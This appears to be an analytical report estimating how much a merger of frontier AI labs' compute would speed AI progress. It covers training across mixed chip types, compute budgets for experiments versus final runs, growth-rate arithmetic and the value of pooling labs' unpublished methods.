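OpenAI, Meta and xAI train mostly on Nvidia's chips, and Google DeepMind trains on TPUs. Anthropic rents both of these as well as Trainium chips, which Amazon designs. The three kinds differ in ways that matter for training:

| | Nvidia GPUs | Google TPUs | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision number formats | 8-bit floating point, and 4-bit on newer chips | 8-bit integers, and 8-bit floating point on the newest chips | 8-bit floating point, including a configurable version |
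| Software that turns code into chip instructions | CUDA | XLA | Neuron |
| Software for exchanging data between chips | NCCL | Part of the XLA system | Part of the Neuron system |
| Network among nearby chips | Up to 72 chips linked through switches | Up to thousands of chips in a grid, each linked to its neighbors | Up to 64 chips in a grid (Trainium2) |

Different number formats round results differently, so a training method that is stable on one chip may need adjusting on another. All three chips can handle a common 16-bit format, which is slower but would do for exchanging updates. Compilers are a bigger problem, because labs write the most heavily used parts of their code for one kind of chip and would have to rewrite and retune them for the others. The networks also differ, so a way of splitting a layer that works well among 72 chips on a switch may be slow among chips wired in a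 grid.

The most direct obstacle is the communication software that adds up gradients from many chips during training, because each chipmaker's version works only with its own hardware. Programmers can get around this by copying the data into a CPU's memory, sending it across the network and copying it onto the other chip, but the extra copying is slow.

*HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that avoids this detour. The ordinary processor still manages the transfer, but the data goes straight from one chip's memory to the other's. The team tested it on Nvidia's A800 chips and chips from three unnamed makers. It moved data between different makers' chips more than six times as fast as Gloo, an existing library that takes the detour. When collecting data from all chips, it reached 86–98% of the speed that the slower maker's chips achieved among themselves, but when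 adding up gradients it reached at most 71% of that speed.

They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mixed servers. With one Nvidia server and one from another maker, each step took only 7.6% longer than with two Nvidia servers. Four servers, two from each maker, were 56% faster than the Nvidia pair alone and 64% faster than the other pair alone. If each pair had kept its full speed, the four would have been about 95% faster than the Nvidia pair, so the mixed cluster lost roughly a fifth of the available speed. Doubling it to eight servers raised its speed by at most 51%, bringing the total loss to about two-fifths. Some of this loss would have happened with identical servers too, because a model this small is hard to spread over many machines.

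A badly chosen split can do much worse. Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026), in *MemX*, tried pipeline parallelism on two makers' chips, one faster and the other with twice the memory. When they divided the model's 32 layers by speed, the faster chip got 21 and ran out of memory. When they divided the layers by memory, the faster chip got only 8 and was idle more than half the time. The pair then ran at 55 trillion FLOP per second, 35% of the two chips' combined speed. Each did better alone, with the faster chip reaching 70 trillion on its 8 layers and the other 86 trillion on its 24.

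The MemX software looks for better ways to arrange a training run across different chips. It can let a chip with little memory discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed, while a chip with more memory keeps them. On a cluster of 20 chips from three makers, it picked the fastest of the measured arrangements, which four earlier programs failed to do. It can also compare more than 31,000 arrangements in under half a minute. The results for larger clusters, of 40 and 60 chips, come only from simulations.

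They also found that the faster chip was only 17% faster than the other on paper but 1.9 times as fast in real training, mainly because its software was better. Analysts' estimates in H100-equivalents use on-paper speeds, so a pool of several makers' chips could have noticeably less or more computing power in practice than estimated.

The chips named in the two experiments do not include TPUs or Trainium, and both experiments used tiny clusters in which different makers' chips had to work closely together. A merged program could avoid most of that close coordination by giving each maker's chips their own full copy of the model, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, and exchanging only updates in the common 16-bit format. Each learner would then contain only one kind of chip, which engineers already know how to handle, and the mismatches in memory and network layout would stay inside it. No one seems to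 have tested this with Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium together.

### Work that suits mismatched chips

A merged program could use some of its chips for reinforcement learning instead of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, some chips can produce the model's attempts at tasks while others use the scored attempts to update the model. The chips that produce the attempts don't need to exchange gradients. They receive a new version of the model from time to time and send back text, which takes up very little space.

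The chips that generate attempts don't need the latest version of the model. Epoch AI explains that attempts often come from a version two to five updates old, so the next version can be sent while the chips keep working. The training chips then run the attempts through the current version before calculating an update, which should also let them correct for small differences in how other chips round numbers. A slow chip produces fewer attempts but doesn't delay the others.

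The company Prime Intellect did this over the internet with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines produced attempts, using four times as much compute as the machines that did the training. Generating artificial training data is even simpler, because the chips need no updates while they work.

The program would still have to make the same model run well on each kind of chip. That is much easier than training on all of them at once, and Anthropic's experience with all three would help. The more compute a program uses for artificial data and reinforcement learning, the less the mismatch between chips matters.

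### A rough estimate of the cost

No one has published a test of combining several labs' chips in one run, so the figures below are estimates based on the much smaller experiments above. The time estimates are the least certain.

| How the program uses the chips | Compute lost | Time to get it working |
|---|---|---|
| One maker's chips at distant sites, with purpose-built links | About 5% | 3–6 months of engineering, and perhaps a year or more to lay cable |
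| One maker's chips at distant sites, on existing links | 0–35% | 3–6 months |
| Several makers' chips in one pre-training run | 10–45% | 6–12 months |
| Other makers' chips produce data and attempts for the training chips | 5–15% | 1–3 months |

The 5% figure comes from Nvidia's test and Epoch AI's design. On existing links, the program could lose almost none of its compute if Decoupled DiLoCo works as well at frontier scale as it has on small models. If it does no better than the earlier version, the program would lose about a third.

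When a run uses several makers' chips, the best case is a 5% loss from distance and another 5% from mismatched chips. Wang and colleagues' two-server test implies roughly that mismatch loss. The worst case combines a one-third loss from distance with the one-fifth mismatch loss they measured on four servers, which leaves a little over half of the compute. A careless split like the one Meng and colleagues tried would lose even more, but engineers would notice it within minutes and change it. The loss for producing data is a guess at how much slower the software would run on unfamiliar chips.

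HetCCL took more than 30,000 lines of code, and it handles only communication. The program would also have to rewrite the labs' training code for each kind of chip, check that small models trained equally well on all of them, and run progressively larger trials. AI that writes code would speed up the rewriting more than the trials. A government could save time by starting from Anthropic's software or by doing the work before the merger. If it started only after the merger, the engineering could take up most of the 11 months that a 3.5-fold increase in compute is supposed to save.

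Losses of 10–45% would reduce the program's compute from 3.5 times OpenAI's to between 1.9 and 3.2 times. A cautious program could pre-train only on the Nvidia chips of OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which would provide about 1.8 times OpenAI's compute after a 5% loss. That is almost as much as the worst case for mixing chip types, and it would leave the TPUs and Trainium chips free to produce attempts and artificial data. A program in a hurry would probably start this way while testing mixed pre-training on smaller models.

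## How much compute can go to one run

A merged program would have more chips than any single lab, but the size of its largest run would also depend on how many of them it was willing to take away from other work. OpenAI uses only a small share of its own chips for its largest run. If it had put all of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents it probably had at the end of 2025 on one job for 100 days at 40% utilization, the run would have reached

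1.74 million × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

No known run has come close. In September 2026 the largest in Epoch AI's database was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that month, was probably about twice as large, since the New York Times put it at nearly 10^27, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026).

An estimate from the hardware gives a similar figure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. In 100 days, 100,000 of them would perform about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about a seventh of what OpenAI's whole stock of chips could have done at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since.

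OpenAI could therefore train much larger models without anyone else's chips. It already plans to bring 400,000 chips online for Astra's successor. If they are the same kind used for Astra and all go to one run, that run could be four times as large as Astra's. Merging the five labs would bring a slightly smaller increase, a factor of 3.5.

Individual data centers are also big enough for larger runs. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. At that rate, the site alone could have matched Grok 4's training compute in about a month and exceeded Astra's by about half in 100 days. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

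A lab can also train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods. Training for nine months instead of 100 days would make a run 2.7 times larger with the same chips, but the model would arrive almost six months later.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

The best breakdown of a lab's compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the R&D money paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. These figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year. Epoch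 AI also had to guess how OpenAI's accounts spread the cost of research compute over several years.

Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated the cost of the two labs' final runs and found the same pattern. The table adds figures for Anthropic from Epoch AI and from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

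| Lab and period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share | Final runs as share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | | | about half | |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third | more than half | |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
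| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese labs, the last column covers slightly different periods from the other columns. MiniMax's higher share comes largely from its Hailuo video models, and without them the share is 12.2%. Denain and Wu had expected labs behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what works for the leaders. MiniMax fits this but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is weak. If they are right, a merged program would still need many experiments, because it would have nobody ahead of it to copy.

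These shares measure spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips used for experiments are idle more of the time, between jobs or after a job fails.

A run's share of a year's compute also doesn't show how many chips it uses while it lasts. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. OpenAI's supply of chips grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents that year, by Epoch AI's estimates, so it probably had around 200,000 mid-year. GPT-4.5 would have used between a fifth and a half of them. Astra seems to have used a seventh or less. If a merged program put as large a share of its chips into its largest run as OpenAI did in 2024, that run could be perhaps two or three times larger than if the program divided its chips as OpenAI does now.

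### Agents that do research

Labs increasingly use inference for their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research staff was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, mostly through agents that write code and run experiments. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. In November, OpenAI reported that the median had reached $2,400 in October. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the top researchers use as much as $23,000 a day.

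OpenAI hasn't said what share of its compute this takes. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers who average $5,000 a day over 250 working days. Both numbers are guesses. The total would be $1.25 billion a year, or 2.5% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. The real cost is presumably lower, because customer prices include a profit. But the median rose fourfold in about two months, and two more increases like that would raise the total to $20 billion a year. Agents could soon use enough chips to cut substantially into the supply for final runs, and a merged program that relied on agents would have to reserve chips for them too.

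### Why experiments come first

Labs run experiments because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or may make its training unstable. Testing whether a method holds up at larger sizes takes a lot of compute, as Epoch AI points out, and a method that fails wastes more compute in a larger run, so labs with the most chips may stick to methods they trust. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long and expensive run.

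The trials that lead up to a run needn't use much compute. Three trials, at a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of full size, would together use about 11% of the run's compute. Labs use far more than that for experiments because they try many ideas at each size. But even a short series of trials takes time, because staff need each result before they can set up the next trial.

More chips shorten a training run only up to a point, because training steps have to run one after another and larger batches eventually stop reducing the number of steps needed. Extra chips also don't help much when staff have to work out why a result looks wrong, or when testers need to see how people misuse a finished model.

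Some problems appear only in full-size training runs. In a video OpenAI released in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team described tracing several apparently unrelated errors to one bug in a standard function for adding numbers. The bug occurred so rarely that a short trial could easily have missed it. A run with many more chips gives such bugs many more chances to appear, and a merged program would face them at a scale no lab has tried.

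GPT-4.5 also shows why a lab might not want the largest run it can manage. The model got a weak reception, and OpenAI made GPT-5's final run smaller because post-training was bringing greater gains. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, expected pre-training to matter again once reasoning methods, like pre-training, needed ten times the compute for each further gain of the same size.

Competition probably also limited the size of GPT-5's final training run. Epoch AI thinks a larger run would have taken more time, and that OpenAI didn't wait because of market pressure. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain the smaller run. A merged program with no American rivals could wait for a larger model, unless it was racing China.

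### What could a merged program free?

Suppose all five labs divide their compute roughly as OpenAI seems to have done in 2025, with 50% for customers, 45% for experiments and 5% for final runs. A merged program could enlarge its final run by taking compute from several places. The shares it takes in the second and third rows below are invented.

| What the program does | Share of the pool for the final run | Compared with all of OpenAI's final runs |
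|---|---|---|
| Combines the five labs' final runs | 5% | 3.5 times |
| Also drops a fifth of experiments as duplicates | 14% | 10 times |
| Also takes a fifth of the compute that serves customers | 24% | 17 times |
| Stops everything else | 100% | 70 times |

These multiples exclude any losses from joining different chips, and the last row describes a program that nobody would run for a whole year. Still, they show that combining final runs offers the smallest gain. Labs use about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, so avoiding a modest amount of duplicated research would free more compute than merging the final runs.

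Nobody outside the labs knows how much of their research is duplicated. The labs rarely publish their failures, so they surely repeat many of one another's. But some repetition is useful, because a method that works in two labs' code is more trustworthy than one that works in only one lab's. A merged program would also have to repeat many experiments anyway to find out which labs' methods work together.

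Taking compute from customers would be technically simpler, since the program wouldn't have to decide which research to give up. The program would lose revenue and usage data, though the loss of data might be small, because OpenAI's products have around a billion users and a program could probably learn most of what it needs from far fewer. Cutting off businesses that use the models for long and difficult tasks might do more harm, because those tasks are closer to what labs now want their models to learn.

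A single lab could make most of these cuts without a merger. OpenAI could make its final runs 10 times larger by giving up its experiments, or 20 times larger by also turning away its customers. It has chosen not to, and a merged program would get the larger multiples in the table only if it made these cuts.

### More experiments or one giant run?

A program that didn't touch the share of the pool used to serve customers would have 3.5 times OpenAI's R&D compute. It could keep experiments at OpenAI's current level and make final runs 26 times larger with the rest, or keep final runs the same size and do 3.8 times as many experiments.

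On paper, a giant run would be better than more experiments for the first few years. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year, though the true factor could be anywhere from two to six. If the pace of that progress rose with the square root of experiment compute, which is only an assumption, 3.8 times the experiment compute would nearly double the pace. The additional progress would still take about three years to be worth as much as a run 26 times larger.

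That comparison overstates the case for the giant run. It assumes that current methods would keep working at 26 times the size, and labs do experiments largely because they can't assume this. The program would also need far more data, and if much of the extra compute went into a larger model, every use of that model would take more compute, including use by research agents. If bigger runs were as valuable as the calculation suggests, labs would be unlikely to spend nine times as much on experiments.

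OpenAI's experience in August suggests that its researchers have plenty of good uses for more experiment compute. On August 7, the company restricted work on Astra because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. OpenAI also calls compute a "gating factor" for progress and says it may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, an increase that OpenAI's agents and its growing stock of chips could each partly explain.

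Economists have tried to measure how far compute limits AI research, without a clear result. In 2025 Cheryl Wu and Parker Whitfill used a decade of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether more research labor can make up for a shortage of compute. One of their models implied that it can. The other, which accounted for useful experiments needing more compute as the largest AI models grow, implied that more of either helps little without more of the other.

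If the second model is right, pooling chips for experiments becomes more valuable as labs add agents, because agents supply far more labor than experiments on the existing chips can use. But suppose a program used its pool to make both its final run and its experiment budget 3.5 times larger. A trial at, say, a tenth of full size would then use 3.5 times as much compute, so the program could run no more of them than OpenAI can now. To test its methods more thoroughly than OpenAI does, it would have to increase its experiment budget faster than the size of its final run, at least at first.

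If a merged program had to move quickly, it would probably do best to spend most of the extra compute from its first few months on experiments, then give the final run a larger share than labs do now. If the experiments went well, it could produce a run well over 3.5 times the size of OpenAI's. Skipping them would risk tying up several labs' chips for 100 days to train a model as disappointing as GPT-4.5.

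## How much time a one-time jump saves

A merger would suddenly give a program several times as much compute, but the largest company would eventually have reached that level by buying chips. The merger saves the time this would have taken. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g^t in t years. Setting g^t equal to the size of the jump, K, gives

time saved = ln K / ln g years,

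where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Jump in compute (K) | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 0.90 years | 0.78 years |
| 4 times | 1.00 years | 0.86 years |
| 10 times | 1.66 years | 1.43 years |

Merging the five labs would probably give the program 3.5 times the largest lab's compute, before any losses from joining their chips. The time saved grows with the logarithm of this multiple, so it changes much less than the multiple does. Raising the multiple from 4 to 10 adds only seven or eight months. If losses reduced it to 1.9, the merger would still save about five months.

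### Larger runs or better models?

The table shows how much sooner a training run of a given size would happen. This is the right measure for Berg and Ho's claim, and for anyone planning power plants or writing laws with thresholds in FLOP. But it overstates how much sooner better models would arrive. Labs improve their methods while they wait for chips, so a run of the same size would produce a better model if it happened a year later.

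To allow for this, replace compute with effective compute. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of a each year, effective compute grows by g × a, and the time saved is ln K / ln(g × a). With fivefold growth in compute and threefold progress in methods, effective compute grows 15-fold a year:

ln 4 / ln 15 ≈ 0.51 years, and ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years.

A fourfold jump is therefore equivalent to about six months of total progress, and a tenfold jump to about ten months. These shorter figures are the relevant ones for estimating how much less time people would have to prepare for more capable AI.

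Compute and methods aren't fully separable, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of better methods made training about 3,360 times more efficient, but perhaps only 20 times for runs as small as 10^16 FLOP. If new methods keep helping larger runs more, a jump in compute would save somewhat more time than the formula implies. A steady threefold improvement each year is also a simplification, because most of the measured gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

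### How fast compute and methods are growing

Most of the growth estimates below come from Epoch AI. Two papers offer useful alternative methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier estimates, giving most weight to the falling cost of running models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models' benchmark scores with the compute used to train them.

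| What is growing | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | 4–6 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data center | 3.3 times | |
| Power capacity of the largest data center | 2.3 times | |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4 times | 1.3–1.5 |
| Efficiency of methods, Epoch AI | 3 times | 2–6 |
| Efficiency of methods, Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.5–7.5 |
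| Efficiency of methods, Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1–50 |

The wide disagreement about how fast methods improve changes the time saved by only about two months. If compute grows fivefold a year, a fourfold jump in compute is worth seven months of total progress when methods improve twofold a year and five months when they improve sixfold.

The trend of fivefold annual growth in training compute may already be out of date. From Grok 3 in early 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the largest known runs grew only about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, a 3.5-fold jump would save more than two years. But labs disclose little, so larger runs may have gone unreported. The slow growth may also be partly a choice, since labs could give their final runs many more chips.

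Two forecasts from Epoch AI also suggest that growth will slow. In June 2026 it expected the record for a single data center to rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million at the start of 2028, or about 2.2-fold a year, though new sites could exceed that forecast. It also expects training runs to reach their maximum useful length of about nine months around 2027. After that, lengthening them further would no longer add to growth, and fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold.

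The most important limit is the supply of chips. Epoch AI argues that once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would need global spending on AI infrastructure to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop, since even flat spending would keep adding chips for years.

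A one-time jump in compute saves more time when compute is growing more slowly. A fourfold jump saves 15 months if compute grows threefold a year, and two years if it grows twofold. Slower compute growth would probably also slow AI progress overall. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Under that assumption, if task length doubles every 131 days when compute grows fivefold a year, it would double about every 192 days when compute grows threefold a year.

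But the multiple would probably shrink at the same time, as the largest labs took a bigger share of the world's chips. With threefold annual growth, a 2.5-fold jump would save ten months, about the same as a 3.5-fold jump saves with fivefold growth. Waiting for the slowdown may not make a merger much more valuable.

### A head start can run out

All these figures assume that the merged program keeps growing as fast as the companies would have. If it does, it stays ahead by the same number of months. If its compute grows more slowly, by a factor of g' each year, its lead ends after

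ln K / ln(g/g') years.

Suppose a merger brings a fourfold jump in compute, but the program's compute then grows threefold a year instead of fivefold, perhaps because private investors have left. After one year the program has 2.4 times the compute the largest company would have had without the merger, and after two years 1.4 times. The lead ends after ln 4 / ln(5/3) ≈ 2.7 years. If the program's compute grows fourfold a year instead, the lead lasts more than six years.

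Methods might also improve more slowly. If they improve twofold a year instead of threefold, and compute grows threefold instead of fivefold, effective compute grows sixfold a year instead of 15-fold. The lead then ends after only a year and a half.

A merger could also make methods improve faster, because researchers would have more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

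speed of progress in methods ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

A program with 3.5 times the largest lab's experiment compute and the same labor would improve its methods about 1.8 times as fast. Methods that had improved threefold a year would improve almost sevenfold, which would at first more than make up for compute growing threefold instead of fivefold. The benefit would fade as the program's lead in compute shrank.

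The formula also allows a rough check of jhallard's worry about lost staff. The program's research labor would have to fall to 36% of the largest lab's to cancel the benefit of 3.5 times the compute. That seems unlikely for a program that inherits five labs' researchers, unless the few people who left were worth more than most of those who stayed. The formula can't account for such differences between researchers, because it treats labor as a single quantity.

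When a new model does unusually well, it can be hard to tell a one-time jump from faster growth. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored about eight points higher on a combined capability index than the company's best model of two months earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that such a gain had previously taken about six months. The index had been rising by about 16 points a year, and the new rate was either 29 or 67, depending on where Anthropic started the new trend line. People watching a merged program might need to see several models before they could tell whether it was moving faster.

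A one-time jump can come with a change in the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought both a one-time gain and a trend two to three times faster on three of four measures. That change came mainly from new ways of training and using models.

### Months spent merging

A merger can't speed up any run that the companies would have finished before the merger was complete. Suppose that merging takes nine months and that the companies' largest runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year. They would have grown 3.3-fold in those nine months, so the merger wouldn't bring runs up to that size any sooner. A run four times as large as today's largest would have come after about ten months, so the merger would bring it forward by about one month.

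Much larger runs can still gain the full ten months, but only if the labs keep adding chips while they merge. After nine months of disruption, the program would then have 4 × 3.3 ≈ 13 times as much compute as the largest lab has today. If the labs stopped buying chips when the government announced the merger, the program would have only four times as much, and would reach that level just one month sooner than the largest lab would have on its own.

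Nine months may be optimistic. The engineering needed to train one model on several makers' chips could take six to twelve months by itself, and the legal fights could last longer. Some of this could happen in advance. If the labs also paused their own training during the merger, the models they had planned for those months would come late.

### What has ten times the compute bought?

Ho and colleagues offer one way to check these conversions against real models. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models used the same methods but different amounts of compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, so a tenfold increase bought

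0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 points.

The best models were improving by 0.55 points a year, so ten times the compute was equivalent to about eight months of progress. Estimates from the three model families range from six to ten months. Each family had only four models, all much smaller than today's frontier models.

Measuring progress by the length of tasks that AI can do gives a similar answer. The testing organization METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length, called the time horizon, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli cites an estimate that better methods account for 46% of the growth, leaving 54% for compute. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase normally takes about 17 months, and getting it all at once would save 54% of that, or about nine months. The plausible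 range for the share due to methods, 31% to 71%, puts the saving between five months and a year.

Compute might account for more of the improvement. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes about three-quarters of the best models' benchmark performance to compute. If the same share applied to their improvement over time, ten times the compute would save about a year. But that analysis ends in early 2025, before reasoning models had made most of their gains.

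A 3.5-fold increase in compute would save about five months by either of the first two methods. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability scores to time horizons, the same increase would roughly double the length of the tasks a model could do, and a tenfold increase would roughly quadruple it.

Better methods can outweigh a larger training run, as OpenAI's models show. Epoch AI's estimates of GPT-4.5's chips and training time imply that it used between 6 and 27 times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 points higher than GPT-4, about the gain expected from compute alone, based on the Llama models. Within six months, GPT-5 scored another 0.56 points higher with less training compute than GPT-4.5.

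### If AI research is already speeding up

The time a merger saves would be worth less if AI were already advancing much faster. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

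This evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less than half of the speedup, since Anthropic would have had good reason to increase its experiment compute as AI made its researchers more productive.

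METR's report led the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, to shorten its forecasts sharply on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, though their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. A superhuman AI researcher here means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

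This was a big change for people who follow AI closely. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had reported that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and had forecast slower growth in training compute.

If the new forecasts are right, a merger that began in January 2027 and took nine months could finish after AI had overtaken the best human researchers. The program could still use its extra chips to run more AI researchers and more of their experiments, but it would have spent those nine months reorganizing. If total progress is twice as fast, a 3.5-fold jump would save less than three months instead of five or six. A three-month halt in research during the merger would cancel that gain.

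## Sharing the labs' secret methods

A merger would pool each frontier lab's unpublished training methods as well as its chips, and a program with access to all of those methods might get more out of every chip. *A small observation about the AI arms race*, a short forum post, argues that if the top labs kept their work secret, their combined insights might produce significantly more capable models than any one lab's could. When Davidson and Hadshar asked whether centralizing would speed up American AI, they considered the speedup from combining compute but not this possible gain.

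### When do gains multiply?

Suppose two labs each have a private method that makes training 1.5 times as efficient. If one method improves the data and the other improves the model's design, a merged program can probably use both, which multiplies its effective compute by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the methods are the same, or can't be used together, the multiplier stays at 1.5 and sharing them adds no efficiency.

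Two methods often fix part of the same weakness, so their combined gain is often smaller than the product of their separate gains. In the small-model experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gains from individual improvements multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a similar shortfall. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for designing and training a model and one public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying those gains gives 44, but the newest data and recipe together made training only about 15 times as efficient.

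In both experiments, the gain was roughly 70% of what multiplication predicts, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, the two labs in the example would get about 1.8 times the effective compute instead of 2.25 times.

The lab with the best methods has the least to gain from sharing. If its private methods are worth a factor of 3 and its rival's are worth 1.5, the merged program gets a factor between 3 and 4.5. That is at most 1.5 times what the better lab already had, which is the relevant figure for whether a merger would beat the leading lab.

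### How quickly secrets spread

The gain from sharing the labs' secret methods depends mostly on how much those methods overlap. Amodei writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every frontier lab regularly finds ways to save compute. Many reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by about two, and occasionally one by ten. Suppose each of five labs has five unpublished 1.2-fold improvements, and the gains multiply fully. If all 25 are different, a merged program adds 20 to what any one lab has, for a gain of 1.2^20 ≈ 38. If four of each lab's five are the same everywhere, the program adds only four, for a gain of about 2.1.

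The labs' secret methods probably overlap a lot, because rivals match one another's advances quickly. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. By January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released R1, which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said essentially replicated o1. Epoch AI points out that several other labs also followed within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

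But reasoning models may have been unusually easy to match. Amodei explained that the training method was so new that even a little spending on it brought large gains, and he expected this to change as labs spent more.

People carry methods between labs too. Brundage says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that secrets are hard to keep because people constantly move between companies. In *AI 2027*, many of the leading company's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and its employees live with people from other AI companies. But some of what researchers know is harder to put into words.

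A lab can match a rival's results with a different method. DeepSeek trained R1 with a reinforcement learning technique of its own, while OpenAI has not published how it trained o1. If both methods teach a model to reason, a program that had both might do little better than a program with only one.

### How far apart are the labs?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* compares the benchmark scores of 809 models after adjusting for their compute and release dates. Its coefficients imply that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI differed in efficiency by factors of only 1.2 to 2.2. These figures are very rough, since the analysis relies on outside guesses about the compute behind many proprietary models. It also excludes reasoning models and stops in March 2025. The gaps grow to between 1.7 and 6.6 when the analysis includes only the larger models from major developers.

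Small gaps in efficiency also don't prove that the labs use the same methods. Two equally efficient labs could know different things of equal value, in which case a merger might add a lot. It would add nothing if they knew the same things.

The evidence about where the large gains of the past came from is better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the improvement it could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers at Google and DeepMind published both, so every lab has them. Most of the other changes the paper tested each gave less than a twofold gain.

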